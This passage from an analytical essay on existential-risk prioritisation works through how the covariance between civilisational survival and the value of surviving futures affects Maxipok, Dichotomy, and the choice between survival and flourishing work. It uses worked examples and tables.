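In the top row, the only worlds at risk are ones that would be worthless if they survived, while in the bottom row every world that survives is worthless. Neither case is credible, but the covariance can reach its upper limit even when every world has some chance of survival. If half of all worlds are certain to survive and are worth 0.2, and the other half have a 60% chance of survival and are worth nothing, the average chance of survival is still 80%, the average value is still 0.1, and removing the risk still gains nothing.

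Hössjer and Sjölander suggest measuring a covariance as a share of the largest one the averages allow, as geneticists do when they study how often two gene variants occur together. When the covariance is positive and average value is below average survival, that maximum is (1 − E[s])E[f], which is also the gain from removing risk when calculated from the averages alone. The measure is therefore the fraction of that gain that the covariance takes away. It is 81% in MacAskill and Trammell's example of well-run and badly run worlds.

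Knowing how widely s and f vary narrows the limits further, because the covariance can't exceed the product of their standard deviations in size. In MacAskill and Trammell's example, the standard deviations are 0.18 and 0.09, and the covariance equals their product, 0.0162, which is the largest value possible. With standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05, the covariance would be between -0.005 and 0.005, and removing all risk would gain between 0.015 and 0.025.

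For someone who thinks survival is very unlikely, the covariance can greatly change the expected value of the future but hardly affects the gain from removing all risk. If average survival is 1% and average value is 10%, the future could be worth up to ten times the product of the averages, but the gain from removing all risk must lie between 0.09 and 0.10.

The limits are much wider if the future can be bad. If f can be as low as −1 and the averages are still 80% and 10%, the covariance can be anywhere from −0.18 to +0.22. Removing all risk could then add as much as 0.2 or subtract as much as 0.2, so the averages alone don't determine whether preventing catastrophes does good or harm.

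### Which problem is larger

The covariance changes the gain from removing all risk and the gain from closing the whole shortfall in value by the same amount, so it cancels out of the difference between them. That difference is always E[s] − E[f], even if some futures are worse than nothing.

Covariance alone thus can't reverse the comparison between equal proportional cuts. It can reverse the choice between two projects if a unit of effort removes a larger share of one problem than of the other. Survival work then wins if its advantage in tractability is greater than the ratio of the two gains, which equals

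1 + (E[s] − E[f]) / (E[f] − E[sf])

The next table gives this threshold for averages of 80% and 10%.

| Covariance | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from closing the whole shortfall | How many times as tractable survival work must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 (lowest) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.0129 | 0.0071 | 0.7071 | 100 |
| 0.0162 | 0.0038 | 0.7038 | 185 |
| 0.02 (highest) | 0 | 0.70 | No finite number is enough |

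The 36 is MacAskill and Trammell's published ratio, and the 185 follows from their two-state example.

Suppose that survival work is 100 times as tractable as flourishing work, so that a grant could remove either 1% of the risk or 0.01% of the shortfall in value. If we multiply the averages, the survival project is worth 0.0002, nearly three times the flourishing project's 0.000072. With the covariance from the two-state example, the survival project is worth 0.000038 and the flourishing project is worth 0.00007, nearly twice as much. The ranking changes at a covariance of about 0.013, roughly two thirds of the maximum.

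The covariance changes this choice only if survival's advantage in tractability lies between the threshold at zero covariance and the true threshold. In its supplement, Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times less tractable than survival and 10 to 100 times more neglected. Tractability here means the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and the same grant is a larger percentage increase for a more neglected problem. Combining these ranges, the share of the risk that a grant would remove is between 0.1 and 10 times the share of the shortfall that the same grant would remove. Even 10 is well below the zero-covariance threshold of 36, so a positive covariance would only strengthen the case for work on flourishing. Survival work could be the better choice only if the covariance were below about −0.058.

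An advantage of 100 per unit of effort therefore requires accepting the top of the tractability range and ignoring any advantage flourishing has from being neglected. Tractability alone is unlikely to provide much more than that. According to the supplement, a problem ten times less tractable than a typical one would need about 1,000 times the resources for 10% progress, while one doubling of resources would nearly solve a problem ten times more tractable than typical. So most problems that people can work on should differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. A hundredfold difference exceeds a threshold of 36 but not one of 185.

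Tractability is less likely to determine the ranking when the averages are more extreme. For example, with average survival at 99% and average value at 1%, the threshold is at least 99 even at the lowest possible covariance.

### Effort that isn't proportional

The cancellation depends on proportional cuts. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* instead treats survival and flourishing as two probabilities, and assumes that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of either, log(p/(1 − p)), by the same amount. A small shift in log-odds changes the probability p in proportion to p(1 − p), so it has the most effect when p is near 1/2 and very little when p is near 0 or 1.

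Under this assumption, flourishing work gains more than survival work only if the average of s × f × (s − f) is positive, which depends on how s and f vary together. Suppose two equally likely worlds have survival chances (s) of 0.9 and 0.5, and their respective chances of flourishing (f) are either 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9. In both cases average survival is 0.7 and average flourishing is 0.5, so proportional cuts favour flourishing.

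If effort produces equal shifts in log-odds, the ranking of survival and flourishing work depends on the covariance. If the safer world is also the better one, a unit of flourishing work gains 0.063 and a unit of survival work gains 0.053. If the safer world is the worse one, flourishing work still gains 0.063, but survival work gains 0.117. Anyone who thinks effort works this way needs to know the covariance, or something close to it, to say which problem deserves priority, even when both are equally tractable.

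### Choosing between ways to survive

If two survival programmes raise s by d₁ and d₂, the difference between their values is the average of (d₁ − d₂) × f. Nothing cancels in this comparison, so a link between value and the cases where each programme works can reverse the ranking.

On MacAskill and Trammell's figures, a programme that adds two percentage points of survival in the badly run world, and nothing in the well-run one, raises average survival by one point and the value of the future by 0.0001. A programme that adds 0.2 points only in the well-run world raises average survival by just 0.1 points, but raises the value of the future by 0.00019, nearly twice as much. *Which World Gets Saved* makes the same kind of comparison between asteroids and nuclear war.

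Forethought calls interventions "optimistic" if they raise survival most where flourishing is likely, and "pessimistic" if they raise it most where flourishing is unlikely. Its rule of thumb is that people working on either survival or flourishing should act as if the other will turn out well. This can favour an optimistic intervention over a pessimistic one that prevents more risk. The rule is sound, but an optimistic intervention can do little if there is little risk where flourishing is likely. If competent worlds are both safer and better, as *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* expects, most of the risk is in worlds where flourishing is unlikely.

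### When the term vanishes

The covariance is zero if s is the same in every state, if f is the same in every state, or if the two vary but are uncorrelated. Multiplying their averages then gives the right value for the future, for removing all risk, and for any proportional cut in risk.

Averages can misrank particular programmes even when the covariance between survival and value is zero. Suppose that the well-run and badly run worlds, worth 0.19 and 0.01, both face a 20% risk, which comes entirely from AI in the well-run world and entirely from nuclear war in the badly run one. The covariance is zero because the probability of survival, s, is the same in both worlds, and removing all risk gains 0.02, as the averages imply. But removing the AI risk gains 0.019, while removing the nuclear risk gains 0.001. An analyst who checked only whether overall safety was correlated with value would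 find no correlation and rank the two programmes as equal.

If f is the same in every state, each percentage point of survival probability is worth the same whichever world it occurs in, so survival programmes can be ranked by how much risk they remove.

### What Dichotomy would have to assume

Dichotomy, the assumption that would make Maxipok safe to follow, does not make f constant, even though it allows only near-worthless and near-best futures. Suppose that every surviving future is worth either 0 or 1, and that the chance of a 1 is 19% in well-run worlds and 1% in badly run ones. Then f is 0.19 in one state and 0.01 in the other, and the covariance is still 0.0162.

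For f to be constant, Dichotomy needs three further assumptions:

- Every near-worthless future counts as a failure to survive. A civilisation that lives on for billions of years and wastes them must be in the same category as an extinct one.
- Each future has settled into its cluster by the date at which the analyst measures survival. Otherwise, the chance of settling into the high cluster later must be the same in every state.
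- The high cluster is narrow and has the same value in every state. If efficient algorithms doubled the value of the best futures, worlds with and without them would differ in f.

Small departures from the last assumption cause little error. If surviving futures are worth between 0.8 and 1, with an average of 0.9, and average survival is 80%, the covariance is at most 0.02 in either direction. So multiplying the averages estimates the value of removing all risk to within about 11%.

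Dichotomy also includes the claim that no action can move a future out of the two clusters. The defence of Maxipok requires this claim to rule out improving futures by degrees, but it isn't needed to make f constant.

An analyst could make the first assumption true by definition by counting only futures worth 1 as survival. In the example, the chance of "survival" becomes 18.6% in the well-run world and 0.6% in the badly run one, f is 1 in both, and the covariance disappears. But preventing an extinction in the badly run world now leads to "survival" only one time in a hundred. The analyst still has to estimate the difference between the worlds, which now appears in d, the amount by which a programme raises the chance of survival, instead of in f.

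*Beyond Existential Risk* considers three arguments for Dichotomy. The one that best supports a constant f is that good societies may keep improving, so that any civilisation able to achieve 1% of the possible value goes on to achieve 90%. If even badly run survivors can achieve that 1%, f hardly varies. The paper objects that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments for it. Such dictators are presumably more common in badly run worlds, so they would bring the covariance back.

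Another argument is that value may have a low upper limit, which most decent futures would nearly reach. But badness seems to have no matching lower limit, since ten times as much suffering seems about ten times as bad. With roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems within reach, the worst future could be over 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best is good. A tiny difference between states in the chance of such a future would then matter more to f than everything else combined.

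The remaining argument is that the best use of resources may produce over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. The paper takes no position on whether this is true. If it is, outcomes do fall into two clusters, but most surviving civilisations could easily end up in the worthless one. Then f would be close to the chance that a civilisation finds and adopts the best use, and there is no obvious reason for that chance to be the same in every state.

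A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, questioned its objection that different groups may divide up the future's resources. The commenter argued that dividing them among vast numbers of groups would support Dichotomy, because the groups' differences would average out and make surviving futures alike. The argument holds for differences due to luck. If 10,000 groups control equal shares and each independently has a 10% chance of using its share well, the total used well will almost always be within one percentage point of 10%. But if the chance is 19% in well-run worlds and 1% in badly run ones, division makes each world's value more predictable without narrowing the gap between the two kinds of world.

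Another commenter proposed a weaker thesis, that most arrangements that could become permanent and lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good, and so would themselves count as existential catastrophes. This may be enough to support Maxipok as a rule of thumb, which is how the commenter understands it. But the rule could still misrank two programmes if one of them mainly saved the exceptions.

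### Futures without a ceiling

The limits also require f to be at most 1. If f can be larger, s × f still can't exceed f, but it can exceed s, and the lower limit of E[s] + E[f] − 1 no longer holds. An improbable state can then dominate the result. When f is at most 1, a state with a 1% probability can add at most 0.01 to the gain from removing risk. In the illustrative example that follows, where f can exceed 1, such a state adds eight times as much.

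| State | Probability | s | f | Contribution to the gain from removing all risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0198 |
| Extraordinary | 1% | 0.2 | 10 | 0.0800 |
| Average or total | | 0.794 | 0.199 | 0.0998 |

Multiplying the average risk of 0.206 by the average value of 0.199 gives 0.041, but removing all risk is worth 2.4 times that. An analyst who ignored the extraordinary state would get 0.02, a fifth of the correct gain. Multiplying the average chance of survival by the average value gives 0.158 for the value of the future, but the true value is 0.099.

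If the extraordinary state were worth 100 instead of 10, removing all risk would gain 0.82, while raising every ordinary surviving future to 1 would gain only 0.71. Survival would become the larger problem, even though 99% of worlds would be unchanged. This is consistent with the ranking result, because E[f] would be 1.1, which exceeds E[s]. But the ranking would depend on the estimated value of one very unlikely state.

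The example isn't possible as stated on MacAskill and Trammell's scale, where futures worth more than 1 have a total probability of at most about 1 in 10,000. A state that rare would have to be worth about 1,000 to have the same effect.

### When the average doesn't exist

Without any ceiling, there may be no average to calculate. Wilkinson's *The Unexpected Value of the Future* models life in the distant future as a set of isolated clusters, such as settlements in galaxies that have drifted too far apart to affect one another. Each cluster is at least as likely to found new ones as to die out. The clusters' lifetimes add up to a finite number of years, but very large totals are likely enough that the average is infinite.

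Those years could be good or bad on average, so good futures contribute plus infinity to the expected value, bad ones contribute minus infinity, and the sum is undefined. Giving this model any probability above zero therefore makes the expected value of the whole future undefined, along with E[f], the covariance, and every gain calculated from them.

Physics might put an upper limit on the value of the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that current theories seem to allow only finitely many arrangements of matter and energy in the accessible universe. Wilkinson accepts that endless growth may be impossible, but argues that even a small probability that it is possible is enough to cause the problem.

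He restores comparisons by extending expected value theory. His method lines up two options' possible values from worst to best and takes the difference at each point. It then leaves out equally probable slices at the top and bottom, averages the remaining differences, and takes the limit as the slices shrink to zero. By this method, raising the chance of survival is an improvement if the distribution of value after survival leans towards good futures, harmful if it leans towards bad ones, and neutral if the two sides balance. Whether to prevent a particular catastrophe would then depend on which way the distribution leans in the worlds that prevention would save.

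The method has two drawbacks for the calculations used here. When the distribution leans towards good futures, any increase in the chance of survival, however small, outranks any finite benefit to people alive today. The method also violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. The state-by-state calculations rely on this principle because they assume that a gain in one state is still a gain once the other states are included.
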